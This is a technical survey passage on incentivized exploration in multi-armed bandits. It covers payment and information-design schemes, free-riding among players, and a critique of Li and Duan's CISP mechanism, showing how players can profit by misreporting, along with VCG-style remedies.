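A customer who gets a discount may write a more favorable review. This can make an inferior arm look like the best, so that people keep choosing it after the discounts end. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Incentivized Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandits under Reward Drift*, assume that a payment of x raises the reported reward by at most lx, where l is a constant, and that nobody can separate this bias from the true reward. They prove that regret and payments still grow only as log T.

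Under UCB, each payment is at most the arm's bonus, so the bias in each report is at most l times the bonus. After n visits, the bias in the arm's average is at most 2l√(2 log t / n). As n grows, this bound shrinks at the same rate as the ordinary uncertainty about the mean. If the average is inflated, players choose the arm without payment and report honestly, which partly corrects it.

The bias still increases the main term of the regret bound by a factor of (l + 1)² and that of the payment bound by a factor of l + 1. With l = 1, the designer may need four times as many visits to an inferior arm before rejecting it.

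The proof relies on small payments causing small biases. If every coupon, however small, added half a star to a review, the bias would not shrink as payments fell, and the proof would fail. The proof also doesn't cover far-sighted players who misreport to earn larger payments later.

### When there are too many arms to try

A designer who wants to explore prices or recipes may face a continuous range of arms. Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits*, assume that similar arms have similar mean rewards, and again allow payments to bias feedback. The designer divides the range into cells of width w, picks one arm from each, and runs UCB with payments on those arms. In d dimensions, this gives about w^(−d) arms.

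Ignoring constants and logarithms, the grid costs up to wT in reward because the best arm may lie between grid points. Learning about the arms on the grid costs up to √(T w^(−d)), and payments are of this order too, since they are at most the sum of the bonuses. The two losses balance when w is about T^(−1/(d+2)), which gives regret and payments of order

T^((d+1)/(d+2)).

The average cost per round still goes to zero, but slowly when the dimension d is large. Over a million rounds, the rate is 0.01 per round in one dimension, 0.03 in two and 0.32 in ten. If the best arm depends on the customer, the dimensions that describe customers also count toward d. The scheme assumes that players choose only among the arms on the grid.

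*Incentivising Exploration and Recommendations for Contextual Bandits with Payments* (Agrawal and Tulabandhula, 2020) considers players whose tastes may follow any pattern, even one chosen to mislead the designer. The designer attaches a random payment or charge to each arm, which varies players' choices and so helps the designer learn. The paper gives a bound of order √T on both regret and payments, but the argument for the payment bound is flawed because it assumes that payments and charges cancel out on average, whereas players tend to pick the arms that happen to carry payments.

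For example, if two arms are equally attractive and their payments are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, the player picks the arm with the higher payment, which averages 0.56σ. Total payments then grow in proportion to T unless the designer reduces σ over time, but the regret bound relies on enough random variation in the payments.

### What the designer has to see

All these schemes require the designer to know which arm a player chose. Han and colleagues point out that a funding agency may be unable to tell whether a scientist pursued an ambitious idea or stumbled on a result. They show that a designer who sees only the reward cannot get players to choose the optimal arms.

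The opposite problem arises when the designer sees choices but not rewards. *Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents* (Kannan, Kearns and colleagues, 2017) studies payments meant to ensure that players are never more likely to choose a worse arm than a better one. A designer who sees everything the players see can achieve this with total payments of order √(k³T) for k arms and T rounds, ignoring logarithms. If the designer sees only their choices and there are at least three arms, the cost grows in proportion to T, because the designer can't tell when it is safe to stop paying the maximum. The designer can reduce the cost to order √(k³T) again by allowing a number of unfair rounds that depends on k but hardly on T.

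A designer who knows more than the players may not need to pay them to explore. In an example that Bimpikis and Papanastasiou take from earlier work, product A's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 5, and B's anywhere from −5 to 5. The first customer buys A and learns its quality. If the second customer sees this result, they try B only when A's quality is negative, which has a probability of 1/6. But if they see only a recommendation, the designer can recommend B whenever A's quality is below 1, which raises the probability to 1/3. The customer is willing to follow the recommendation because A's average quality in those cases is 0, the same as B's. *How to incentivize self-interested agents to explore when they prefer to exploit?* (2024) surveys schemes of this kind.

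### Players who wait for others to explore

Far-sighted players may free-ride on one another's trials. A player who learns alone and does well on every set of arms must have regret that grows at least as fast as log t. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2020) show in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* that a player who watches such a learner can keep regret below a constant, in many cases by seeing only how often the learner chooses each arm.

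In *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, Hörner, Klein and Rady (2021) study a game that includes two standard models of this problem. Each player chooses between a safe arm and a risky arm, and the risky arm is either good for everyone or bad for everyone. Players can use the same arm without reducing each other's rewards, and they see all choices and rewards. In Bolton and Harris's model, rewards from the risky arm fluctuate continuously, so beliefs change gradually. In the model of Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), the risky arm gives occasional lump sums if it is good and none if it is bad, so a single lump sum proves that it is good.

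In an example from Hörner and colleagues, five players choose between a safe arm that yields 1 per unit of time and a risky arm that yields 1.6 if good and 0.3 if bad. A designer would have everyone use the risky arm until the probability that it is good fell to 0.27, while a player on its own would stop at 0.45.

If the players' choices instead depend only on their shared belief and all use the same rule, then in equilibrium they stop exploring when the belief falls to 0.40 and divide their time between the arms when it is between 0.40 and 0.53. They explore full-time only above 0.53, where exploring sacrifices almost no expected payoff, since the two arms are equally good on average at 0.54. They keep exploring below 0.45 because good news would encourage the others to explore, but this encouragement only partly offsets free-riding.

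A subsidy can correct the shortfall. At a belief of 0.27, a player who uses the risky arm gives up about 0.35 per unit of time, and the information is worth a fifth of that to each of the five players. The designer must cover the other four-fifths, or about 0.28. This assumes that the designer raises the money through fixed, equal charges, so that players are no richer or poorer overall. A myopic player would need the full 0.35, but a far-sighted player will accept part of the loss in return for the information.

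### Sharing the work without payments

Hörner and colleagues show that players can sometimes overcome free-riding by punishing it. As long as nobody shirks, everyone keeps exploring until their belief that the uncertain arm is good falls to a low level. If one player switches to the safe arm too early, all players stop exploring unless they are very optimistic about the uncertain arm, and they return to the original plan only after a random delay. The player who switched gets the safe arm's payoff but loses the information from everyone else's trials.

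When beliefs change gradually, as in Bolton and Harris's model, this threat can support the efficient amount of exploration, provided players can revise their choices often enough. Near the point where exploration should stop, players stay cautious after a little good news, so they are still willing to carry out the punishment. The same holds in the five-player example, where the gradual part of the rewards carries very little information. The players there can get arbitrarily close to the efficient cutoff of 0.27.

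In Keller, Rady and Cripps's model, the threat is much weaker. After one lump sum, everyone knows the risky arm is good and uses it forever, so nobody can punish a player who shirked just before. In the best equilibrium, players explore at full intensity but stop at the same belief as a lone player would. When lump sums are informative but not conclusive, the outcome lies between these cases. It is efficient only if one lump sum leaves players no more optimistic than a lone player is when it stops exploring.

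Even where an efficient equilibrium exists, players may not find it. The same game also has equilibria in which each player earns only what it would earn alone. Hörner and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment on the Keller, Rady and Cripps model in which people took turns exploring instead of following the best equilibrium. A subsidy does not require players to agree on a punishment.

### When players see choices but not results

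Free-riding leads to too little exploration when results are public. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, prove that players can explore too much when they see each other's choices but not each other's results. In their model, two players alternate between a safe arm and a risky one, and a single success proves that the risky arm is good. A player who succeeds stays on the risky arm, so one who has failed may try it again to look successful, hoping the other will explore too.

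Suppose the arm is bad, so that every trial fails. With public results, the players stop after as many trials as one player would make alone, which is at most the efficient number. With private results, they make at least as many trials as one player would alone. Renault and colleagues also show that, in equilibria where players don't randomise and each treats a switch to the safe arm as a sign of failure, the number of trials is more than the efficient number minus two and at most twice the efficient number. Some games have equilibria arbitrarily close to this upper limit.

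The simplest case is a duplicated trial. Suppose using the risky arm costs 1, and a good arm returns 2.5 with probability 0.8. Both players think the arm is good with probability 0.45 and discount each round by a factor of 0.7. The first player tries the arm and fails, which lowers its belief to 0.14. A designer who saw the failure would stop, since further trials are worthwhile only when the belief is above 0.16. But the second player knows only that the first one tried the arm. Trying it now is worth 0.91 to the second player, while waiting to see whether the first continues is worth 0.84, so it repeats the failed trial.

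The second player tries the arm without a subsidy, so paying one would waste money. Before anyone knows the first player's result, the second player's turn is worth 1.03 to the two players together, including what the first might learn from it. A one-off toll of just over 0.07 would make the second player wait, reducing this value to 0.84. Publishing the first player's result instead would raise the value from 1.03 to 1.20, because the second player would join at once after a success and stay away after a failure.

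But publishing results tempts players to free-ride again. The first trial has an expected immediate loss of 0.10, and a player who thinks the other will go first can wait, avoid this loss, and still learn the result. The designer can remove the temptation by publishing results and paying the first player just over 0.10 to try the arm.

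## Can payments guide far-sighted players who hold private observations?

A designer who sees every result can calculate how much a player loses by making a trial and pay that amount. If only the players see their rewards, the designer has to ask them, and far-sighted players may choose their answers to influence later rounds. Li and Duan propose a mechanism that combines recommendations, tolls and subsidies, and they conclude that it lowers the price of anarchy to 1. That conclusion holds if players report honestly, but the mechanism's payment formulas give them reasons to lie.

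### Why the designer needs reports

Players in Li and Duan's game learn only from their own rewards, so they soon hold different estimates of the same arms. The designer sees which arms they choose, as a spectrum regulator can by monitoring channels, but doesn't see their rewards.

The designer pools the players' estimates to find the N best arms, and also uses them to work out how much each player expects to lose by leaving its favorite arm. A player can therefore gain by falsely reporting that a good arm is poor, which keeps others away from it, or by exaggerating the payment it needs.

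### When there is nothing to reveal

Li and Duan first prove that a designer who uses no money and only chooses what to tell each player cannot keep the price of anarchy finite. The proof uses the worst case from their price-of-anarchy theorem, in which players with a discount factor near zero all stay on arm 1 because they believe it is more than N times as good as any other. Since nobody tries the other arms, the designer gets no new information about them, and its messages cannot change what players believe.

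This argument assumes that the designer learns only from the players. A designer that had tested the arms itself could announce that they are all worth nearly 1, and the players would spread out.

The argument also depends on impatience. Li and Duan state the result for far-sighted players, but the proof uses a discount factor near zero, which makes players myopic. Under their switching rule, a player who values later rounds as much as the current one will try an arm it has never observed. Li and Duan also give misreporting as a reason why information fails, but it plays no part in the proof, and players in the worst case have seen nothing worth hiding.

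A simpler argument applies to myopic players who already know the arms. In the two-arm example with means of 0.9 and 0.3 and equal splitting, arm A gives a player more than arm B whatever the other player does, so no message can persuade either player to choose B, however much the designer knows. The loss from crowding alone, however, is always less than a factor of 2.

### Where information alone can work

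Recommendations can reduce crowding when the designer knows more than the players. Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como (2025), in *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, study a designer who sees the state of every road and sends each driver a private message. They derive conditions under which these messages minimize total travel time without tolls.

For example, suppose that route A in the earlier two-route example is sometimes blocked, which adds 1 to its travel time. The best pattern still puts a quarter of the drivers on A when it is clear, but none when it is blocked. The designer recommends A to those drivers and B to the rest. If A is clear half the time, a driver who is recommended B thinks that A is clear with probability 3/7 and expects it to take 0.68. Route B always takes 1/2, so the driver stays there. The recommendations work as long as A is clear no more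 than 8/11 of the time. If drivers could see that A was clear, half of them would take it instead of a quarter.

A designer who starts with no private knowledge can sometimes gain some from the players. *Bayesian Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and colleagues, 2016) considers groups of myopic players who arrive in each round, affect one another's rewards and then leave. The designer sees all choices and rewards but can only recommend actions. An action is explorable if players can be led to try it by some recommendation policy they are willing to follow.

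For example, suppose two new players arrive in each round and split the reward if they choose the same arm. Arm A either always gives 0.8 or always gives 0.2, with equal probability. Arm B either always gives 0.8, with probability 1/4, or always gives nothing. The first two players both choose A, because half of A's reward averages 0.25 and all of B's averages 0.20. The designer now knows what A gives, but the next two players do not.

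The designer always sends one of the new players to B if A gives 0.2, and does so half the time if A gives 0.8. A player who is recommended B therefore believes with probability 2/3 that A gives 0.2. Joining the other player on A would give an expected (2/3) × 0.10 + (1/3) × 0.40 = 0.20, the same as B, so the player is willing to follow the recommendation. But if everyone knew from the start that A gives 0.8, the designer would have no information to withhold, and B would not be explorable. This is close to Li and Duan's worst case, in which players are sure that arm 1 is far better.

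Mansour and colleagues construct a policy that finds and tries every explorable action. Its total loss relative to the best acceptable recommendation policy stays below a constant when rewards are fixed and grows as log T when they are random. The constants depend on players' initial beliefs. In *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015), which treats one player per round, the loss from persuading players to try an arm that looks worse can be arbitrarily large, even with two arms. Players must also trust the designer to follow the announced policy.

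Far-sighted players have their own reason to explore, and information policy can strengthen or weaken it. *Optimal dynamic information provision in traffic routing* (Meigs, Parise and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with 40 drivers, two roads and two rounds. Travel time on the safe road is 10 plus the number of drivers on it. Travel time on the risky road is 0.9 times its number of drivers if the road is good and 150 times that number if it is bad.

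Suppose the risky road is good with probability 0.55. The first driver to try it expects a trip of 68, compared with 50 on the safe road. If the other drivers learn nothing, the driver who tried it is alone on the good road in the second round, and the expected saving of 27 exceeds the initial loss of 18. If everyone learns the result, 26 drivers use the good road. The expected saving then falls to about 15, which is less than the initial loss, so nobody tries the road.

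The best policy is to tell some of the other drivers. Their formulas give the following results for this case:

| Who learns that the road is good | Drivers on it in the second round | Expected total travel time over two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Nobody tries it | 4,000 |
| Only the driver who tried it | 1 | 3,931 |
| That driver and 18 others | 19 | 3,416 |
| Designer assigns all routes | 24 | 3,393 |

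Meigs and colleagues give a recommendation scheme for a road whose condition keeps changing over an unlimited number of rounds. The scheme's performance approaches the optimum as drivers become more patient. If any driver disobeys, the designer publishes all its information from then on, which removes the advantage of following recommendations.

Hiding too much can also be harmful. Li and Duan (2025), in *To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games*, study myopic drivers who choose between a safe route and risky routes with changing conditions. If drivers see all travel times, the price of anarchy is at least 20 when one driver arrives in each round and the discount factor is 0.95. If they see nothing, it is unbounded. The proposed scheme always recommends a route but reveals current travel times only when an uninformed driver would take a risky route and the safe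 one is better for society. This limits the price of anarchy to 1.9 at the same discount factor and to 2 in general.

None of these schemes needs to guard against false reports, because the designer sees the state of the roads or the results of players' choices, or players are assumed to report truthfully.

### The mechanism in four steps

Li and Duan call their own scheme the Combined Informational and Side-Payment mechanism, or CISP. It repeats four steps in every round:

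1. Each player reports the arm it would choose on its own, its estimate of every arm, and how many observations each estimate rests on. The designer pools the reports and finds the N arms it would use if it controlled everyone.
2. Some players may prefer an arm outside this set. The designer privately recommends an empty arm in the set to each of them and pays them nothing.
3. If n players want the same arm in the set, the one with the highest estimate of it, m, stays and pays a toll. The designer asks the others to move to empty arms in the set and pays them a subsidy. It fills each empty arm with the player who would lose least by moving there.
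4. The designer checks what players actually chose. Anyone who ignored a recommendation pays a penalty much larger than 1, the highest possible reward in a round. The designer uses this money to compensate any player whose arm the offender joined.

The toll on the player who stays is

(n − 1)m / n,

and the subsidy for a player who moves to an arm that it values at e is

m/n − e.

Both payments leave a player with m/n by its own estimates. The player who stays expected m/n from sharing the arm. The players who move expected at most m/n from sharing, because their estimates of the crowded arm are no higher than m.

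Suppose two players have each observed three arms 100 times. The first values A at 0.9 and the second values it at 0.8. Both value B at 0.3 and the third arm at 0.05. Each would choose A even if it had to share it, since half of A is worth 0.45 to the first player and 0.40 to the second. The designer wants one player on A and the other on B. The first player keeps A and pays 0.9/2 = 0.45, while the second moves to B and receives 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15. Each ends up with 0.45, and the designer has 0.30 left over. If the designer divided this equally, both players would have 0.60, as they did under the direct payment of 0.30 in the original two-arm example.

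The penalty matters more in larger groups. Suppose three players all value A at 0.9 and the next two arms at 0.2 and 0.1. Each expects 0.30 from sharing A. Under the mechanism, one player stays and pays 0.60, and the others receive 0.10 and 0.20 to move, so all three end up with 0.30. But if the other two follow their recommendations, a player who secretly returns to A shares it with only one other and gets 0.45 instead of 0.30. The designer therefore announces that such a player will owe the toll plus the penalty.

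### Why the budget balances

On each crowded arm, the toll covers the designer's subsidies. If n players want the arm, at most n − 1 of them move, and each mover receives m/n − e. Because every e is at least zero, the total subsidy cannot exceed (n − 1)m/n, which is the toll the remaining player pays. When all n − 1 players move, the surplus equals the sum of the movers' own estimates of their new arms. This sum is 0.30, the value of B, in the two-player example and 0.2 + 0.1 in the three-player example.

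Payments can solve the problem that information could not, as the same calculation shows. Suppose ten players believe that arm 1 is worth 0.99 and every other arm 0.05. Without payments, they all choose arm 1 for an expected 0.099 each. Under the mechanism, one player pays 0.891 to use arm 1, and the other nine receive 0.049 each to try different arms. The designer keeps 0.45. If the other arms are actually worth 0.95, the nine players discover this even though no one knew it beforehand. They then no longer want to return to arm 1, and the payments can stop.

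Players may end up worse off than before, even if they are no worse off by their own estimates. The player with the highest estimate stays and pays based on that estimate, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. In the two-player example, the pooled estimate of A is 0.85. At that value, the first player gets 0.40 after the toll, compared with 0.425 from sharing A. This is a form of the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win the auction and pay too much.

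### Profitable lies

Li and Duan argue that the penalty deters misreporting because a player who ignores its recommendation must have misreported. But a player can also misreport and then follow the designer's recommendation.

They do not test this possibility, but its effects are easy to calculate from the payment formulas. The table shows what happens in the two-player example if one or both players lie. Net rewards use the players' true estimates.

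| Reports | First player pays | Second player receives | Net rewards, first and second | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.450 | 0.150 | 0.450 and 0.450 | 0.30 |
| First reports 0.81 for A | 0.405 | 0.105 | 0.495 and 0.405 | 0.30 |
| Second reports 0.10 for B | 0.450 | 0.350 | 0.450 and 0.650 | 0.10 |
| Both lie | 0.405 | 0.305 | 0.495 and 0.605 | 0.10 |

The first player's estimate of A is still the highest after the lie, so it keeps A at a lower toll. Its gain of 0.045 comes from the second player, whose subsidy depends on the same report. The second player's lie makes B look like a greater sacrifice, so that player receives a larger subsidy. Its gain of 0.20 comes from the designer's surplus. The pooled estimate of B falls only to 0.20, still above the third arm's 0.05, so the designer's recommendations don't change. Both players obey them, so the penalty never applies.

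The first player takes some risk. If it reported 0.79, the second player would keep A and the first would move to B and end up with 0.40 instead of 0.45. Understating B is safer for the second player, because if it turned out to have the highest estimate of A, it would stay there and its report on B would not affect what it paid.

Patience does not discourage these lies. Because the designer never sees the rewards, a player can repeat the lie in every round and lose nothing later, as long as the recommendations stay the same.

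These lies change only the payments, but others can also reduce welfare. Suppose the third arm, C, is worth 0.2 instead of 0.05, and the players still value A at 0.9 and 0.8. Each has observed A 50 times. The second player has supplied 90 of the 100 observations of B but only 10 of the 100 observations of C. If it reports that it never succeeded on either arm, the pooled estimates fall to 0.03 for B and 0.18 for C.

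The designer now sends the second player to C with a subsidy of 0.45, which gives it 0.65 in total. To be sent to B instead, it would have to report at least 0.167 for B, and it would end up with at most 0.583. Its most profitable lie therefore puts it on the worse arm and lowers total welfare by 0.10.

### What the proof establishes

Li and Duan's proof that the mechanism is incentive compatible treats three groups of players separately: those who prefer an arm outside the designer's set, those who stay on a crowded arm and pay, and those who receive a subsidy to move. For each group, the proof compares following the recommendation with choosing another arm. It does not compare reporting honestly with reporting falsely and then following the recommendation, which is the comparison incentive compatibility requires.

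The proof comes closest to addressing the issue when it considers a player who stays on the recommended arm. For this case, Li and Duan write that "misreporting its observation will not enhance its expected reward on this arm." That is true of the reward from the arm itself, but misreporting can still raise the player's total payoff because the toll or subsidy depends on the report.

The second step, where players change arms without payment, also has a gap. Li and Duan argue that a recommendation reveals good news about the new arm, and that a selfish player needs less good news to switch than the designer does. They support this by comparing the ranges in which the two switching thresholds must lie, but these ranges can overlap. For a player alone on an arm with an estimated mean of 0.5 and 20 observations, who is considering an empty arm with 4 observations, both thresholds lie between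 0.405 and 0.5. If the designer's were 0.42 and the player's 0.48, the designer might recommend a trial that the player would rather avoid, and only the penalty would make the player obey.

If reports are honest and the penalty is large enough, the main result follows. The designer has the same information as one who controls every choice, and each player does as it recommends. The price of anarchy is then 1, and learning the arms takes time of the same order as it would for a designer in full control. The penalty alone is enough to make players obey. The payments in the third step are meant to ensure that players who have to leave a crowded arm, or pay to keep it, expect to be no worse off.

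Some designers may not need reports. A base station that receives every transmission can count each device's successes and calculate the device's estimates itself, which leaves the device little to misreport. The result is least reliable when only the players can see the rewards, which is the case the mechanism is meant for.

### Simulations with honest players

Li and Duan run three simulations, none of which tests misreporting. The first checks the assumption that players can treat one another's estimates as equal to their own. Five players with random initial guesses share eight arms for 1,000 rounds, with a discount factor of 0.95. Averaged over 100 runs, the players' estimates of one arm stay close together and approach its true mean of 0.22. But averages over many runs can agree even if players hold very different estimates within each run, so this result only weakly supports the assumption.

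The second simulation measures how well eight players learn twelve arms when they all start with a guess of 0.5 and have a discount factor of 0.95. After 500 rounds, the learning error is still above 0.05 both for selfish players and for players under a scheme that only hides information. Under CISP it falls below 0.02 by round 250. Li and Duan divide the length of each player's error vector by the number of arms, so an error of 0.02 on their scale corresponds to a typical error of about 0.07 per arm, and 0.05 corresponds to about 0.17.

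The third simulation ran two to ten players on twelve arms for 2,000 rounds. With ten players, it produced the ratios of optimal to selfish reward mentioned earlier, which were above 10 at a discount factor of 0.05 and about 2 at 0.95. Every player initially values arm 1 at 0.99 and the others at 0.05. The true means are between 0.92 and 0.99 in the first case, while most arms other than arm 1 are worth about 0.24 in the second. In both cases, hiding information gives similar results to selfish play, while the ratio for CISP stays close to 1.

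The ratio of more than 10 exceeds the bound in Li and Duan's theorem. With the means used in that case, the ten best arms are worth 9.58 in total, and dividing by 0.99 gives a maximum of about 9.7. Players in this simulation start on the best arm, so crowding on a bad arm cannot explain the difference. Random rewards may explain it if Li and Duan calculated the ratio for each of their 50 runs and then averaged the ratios. At a discount factor of 0.05, almost all the weight is on the first round. If arm 1 fails in that round, the ratio for that run is about 100, and one such run in 50 raises the average by almost 2.

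### Selling pooled observations

Another approach lets players buy one another's observations. *Pay to Learn, Share to Earn* (Pavamana and Singh, 2026) describes a market run by a central server. M players learn about the same arms but do not reduce one another's rewards, so the market deals only with the information externality. Each player uploads every result and receives a small fee. A player pays a price B to see what the others have reported about an arm since the player's last purchase.

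The server announces how often everyone has chosen each arm, so players know how much data is available before they buy. A player buys data on an arm when there are at least B times as many new observations as it already has, which narrows its confidence interval by a factor of at least √(B + 1). It stops buying data on an arm once it is confident that the arm is the best. With B = 3, a player with 20 observations waits until there are 60 new ones. After the purchase it has 80, so it next waits for 240. Purchases therefore become rare, and the expected number for the best arm is at most about 7.6 in 10,000 rounds.

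The main term in the bound on the group's regret, leaving out the cost of purchases, is proportional to

min{M, B + 1} × log T.

For 50 players, this term is about 50 times as large as for a single learner without sharing, but only 4 times as large when B = 3. The benefit may take a long time to appear, because the full bound has another term that grows with the number of players and arms. With 50 players, 20 arms and a standard width for the confidence intervals, the main term contributes about 830 to the bound on visits to an arm 0.6 below the best after 10,000 rounds, and the rest contributes about 4,030.

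Pavamana and Singh take the price as given and do not derive the best one. In their simulations, the server's profit is highest at an intermediate price, which rises from about 10 for 20 players to about 45 for 50 players. At these prices, players would lose much of the guaranteed benefit of sharing. With 50 players and B = 45, the factor in the regret bound is 46, compared with 50 if nobody bought anything. Since the server can copy data at almost no cost, a designer who cares about welfare would charge much less. Players also follow a rule of thumb when buying, rather than calculating whether the data is worth its price to them.

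The model assumes that players share every observation, and Pavamana and Singh leave the decision to share for future work. Crowding would make this assumption harder to defend. In the two-arm example, a player who alone knows that A is good loses 0.45 per round if the other finds out, while the fee in the profit simulation is only 0.01 per upload. The player would do better to withhold its results, or to upload false ones and still collect the fee. *Incentivized Truthful Communication for Federated Bandits* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats sharing as a choice. Its server pays learners to take part, and because a learner's payment does not depend on the cost it reports, the learner has no reason to exaggerate that cost. This guarantee does not cover the rewards that learners report.

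## What must be given up to obtain honest reports?

In Li and Duan's mechanism, a player can lower its toll by changing its own report. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule removes this incentive by basing each player's payment on the other players' reports. It works well in a single round if players know what each arm is worth to them. But it can leave players worse off than no scheme at all, and it is harder to use when they are still learning about the same arms.

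### Charging players for the loss they cause

Each player reports what every arm is worth to it, and the designer picks the allocation with the highest total reported value. The designer then charges each player the total value the others could have had without that player, minus what they actually get.

Suppose the first player values A at 0.9, the second values it at 0.8, and both value B at 0.3. These values are private, as when a channel suits one radio better than another. The designer gives A to the first player and B to the second, for a total value of 1.2. Without the first player, the second would get A, worth 0.8, instead of B, worth 0.3, so the first player pays the difference of 0.5. The second pays nothing, because the first would get A even if the second were absent.

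The first player's report affects whether it gets A but not the price it pays. It ends up with 0.40 if it reports honestly, compared with 0.30 if it understates its value and gets B. The second player could win A by reporting more than 0.9, but it would then pay 0.60 for the first player's loss and keep 0.20 instead of 0.30. In general, a player's payoff equals the total value of the allocation minus an amount it cannot influence, so it does best when the designer maximises the true total.

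VCG is individually rational here if staying out means using no arm. But without the designer, the players would share A and expect 0.45 and 0.40. Both are worse off under VCG, because the designer keeps more than the whole gain in welfare. It could return the money:

| | First player | Second player | Designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing A, no payments | 0.450 | 0.400 | 0 |
| VCG | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.50 |
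| VCG with revenue split equally | 0.650 | 0.550 | 0 |
| Same, but second player reports 0.89 for A | 0.605 | 0.595 | 0 |

The equal split makes both players better off than sharing A, but it gives the second player a reason to lie. Reporting 0.89 for A raises the first player's price to 0.59, and the second player receives half of the increase. If the second player does not know how much the first values A, it may exaggerate too much and win A even though the first player values A more.

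A fixed refund keeps reports honest. Refunds of 0.15 each would leave the players with 0.55 and 0.45, but the designer has to set the refunds before seeing the reports. If the second player had valued A at only 0.4, the designer would collect 0.10 and pay out 0.30 in refunds.

With more players, the designer can safely return most of the money. Suppose there are three players and three arms. Arm A is the best and the other two are equally good, and the players' premiums for A over the others are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The first player gets A and pays 0.50. The designer can then give each player a third of the lower premium reported by the other two. These rebates total 0.43. Their total can never exceed the price, and no player can affect its own rebate.

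### Two impossibility theorems

The Green-Laffont theorem shows why the designer cannot return all the money it collects. If players may value the allocations in any way, no scheme can always choose the efficient allocation, make honest reporting best for each player whatever the others report, and have payments that always sum to zero.

The two-player example shows why. An efficient scheme with fully honest reports must pay each player the other's reported value, plus an extra amount that does not depend on the player's own report. In VCG, this amount is a charge for what the other could have had alone. Suppose both players value B at 0.3, and consider the four cases in which each values A at 0.8 or 0.9. Total welfare is 1.1 if both value A at 0.8 and 1.2 otherwise. For payments to cancel, the extra amounts must offset total welfare in every case. They must therefore offset 1.1 + 1.2 = 2.3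 over the two cases where the players' values for A match, and 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4 over the two where they differ. But each player's extra amount depends only on the other's report, so both pairs of cases contain the same extra amounts, which cannot offset both 2.3 and 2.4.

The budget can balance if honest reporting only has to be each player's best choice on average, given what players believe about each other. Suppose each player's value for A is drawn independently and uniformly from 0.3 to 1, and both players know this. The designer charges each player the average loss its report causes the other player, and gives that player the money. A player who values A by x more than B pays x²/1.4, so the first player pays 0.26 and receives 0.18. The first player ends up with 0.82 and the second with 0.38.

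The second player gets slightly less than the 0.40 it expected from sharing A, but it expected 0.60 from the scheme before hearing the other player's report. Whatever its value for A, a player expects to gain at least 0.18 by taking part, so both players have reason to join. The scheme is also efficient and balanced, but the designer must know the distribution of values, and the players must believe that values follow that distribution.

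The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem shows that this can fail if one player owns the arm. Suppose a seller and a buyer have independent private values drawn from overlapping continuous ranges. No scheme can ensure all at once that they trade exactly when the buyer values the item more, that both expect to benefit from taking part, and that nobody else adds money. This holds even if honest reporting only has to be the best strategy on average.

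If the first player owned A in the last example, an efficient scheme would need an average subsidy of about 0.12 per round. The theorem does not apply when the alternative is equal sharing, because then neither player can keep A to itself. A regulator who wants channels to change hands efficiently may therefore find it easier to design the scheme before granting exclusive licences.

### Players who learn as they go

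*The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) extends VCG to players who receive new private information in every round. Each player reports its current beliefs, and the designer chooses the allocation that maximises expected discounted welfare. Each player then pays the reward the others lose in this round because of its presence, plus the discounted fall in their expected later rewards caused by this round's choice.

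This payment can be much smaller than in a single round. Suppose three players each need an arm once, for jobs worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the arm were available only once, the first player would pay 0.60. If it is available every round, the first player only delays the other two jobs by one round. This reduces their combined value from 0.87 to 0.783, so the first player pays the difference, 0.087.

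In another of their models, bidders compete for a single arm, and only the winner learns what the arm is worth to it. The winner pays (1 − δ)W, where δ is the discount factor and W is the highest total value the other bidders could expect if the winner were absent. The losers pay nothing.

For example, suppose a channel gives one radio 0.50 per round. A second radio believes the channel has a 40% chance of always working for it and a 60% chance of never working for it. With δ = 0.9, the designer gives the second radio a trial, because a success would be worth more than the reward lost now. The second radio expects only 0.40 from the trial but willingly pays 0.50, since it would gain 0.50 in every later round if the channel worked. Adding a third radio with the same prospects as the second would raise the price to 0.67. This is more than either rival expects from the channel in the current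 round, because the price includes the value of the option to try the third radio and switch back.

The second radio pays for its own exploration because nobody else can use what it learns. Whatever has happened so far, honest reporting is its best choice if the others are also honest. The designer runs no deficit in any round, and no player wants to leave if the designer would then serve the others efficiently. Bergemann and Välimäki also prove that, when players' preferences can vary widely enough, no other efficient mechanism offers the same guarantees while charging nothing to players who can no longer affect the allocation. A designer who wants to return the surplus must therefore weaken one of these conditions.

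*An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Athey and Segal, 2013) balances the budget in every round by making honesty best only on average. It builds on the expected-loss scheme described above. That scheme cannot simply be repeated, because a player's report in one round may change what others are expected to gain or lose in the next, and therefore the money the player receives from them. Athey and Segal's mechanism instead pays each player the change in the others' expected total reward caused by that player's latest report. Before the report arrives, the others expect this change to average zero, so they cannot profit by influencing it. Getting players to participate is harder than under the dynamic pivot mechanism and may require them to be very patient. *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Csóka, 2021) proposes a more robust version.

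### When one player's evidence changes another's value

Bergemann and Välimäki assume that each player's information concerns only its own rewards and is independent of what the others know. In most shared bandits, players learn about the same arms, so one player's report changes the designer's estimate of an arm's value to everyone.

Suppose everyone knows that A is worth 0.9 and B 0.3, but only the first player has tried a third arm, C, which is worth 0.1. The first player has priority on A. If the first player is honest, the designer sends the second player to B and charges the first player 0.60. If the first player claims that C is worth 0.8, the second player appears to lose only 0.10 by not having A. The first player then pays 0.10, the designer sends the second player to C, and welfare falls from 1.2 to 1.0. The VCG price no longer prevents lying because it depends on the first player's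 own report.

The designer could wait and charge the first player for the second player's actual loss. If the designer can see the rewards on C, the first player gains nothing by exaggerating. If the designer has to ask the second player, the answer does not affect the second player's own payment, so that player has no reason to lie in a single round. But the designer would also use the answer to assign arms in later rounds, so the second player might gain by making C look better or worse than it is.

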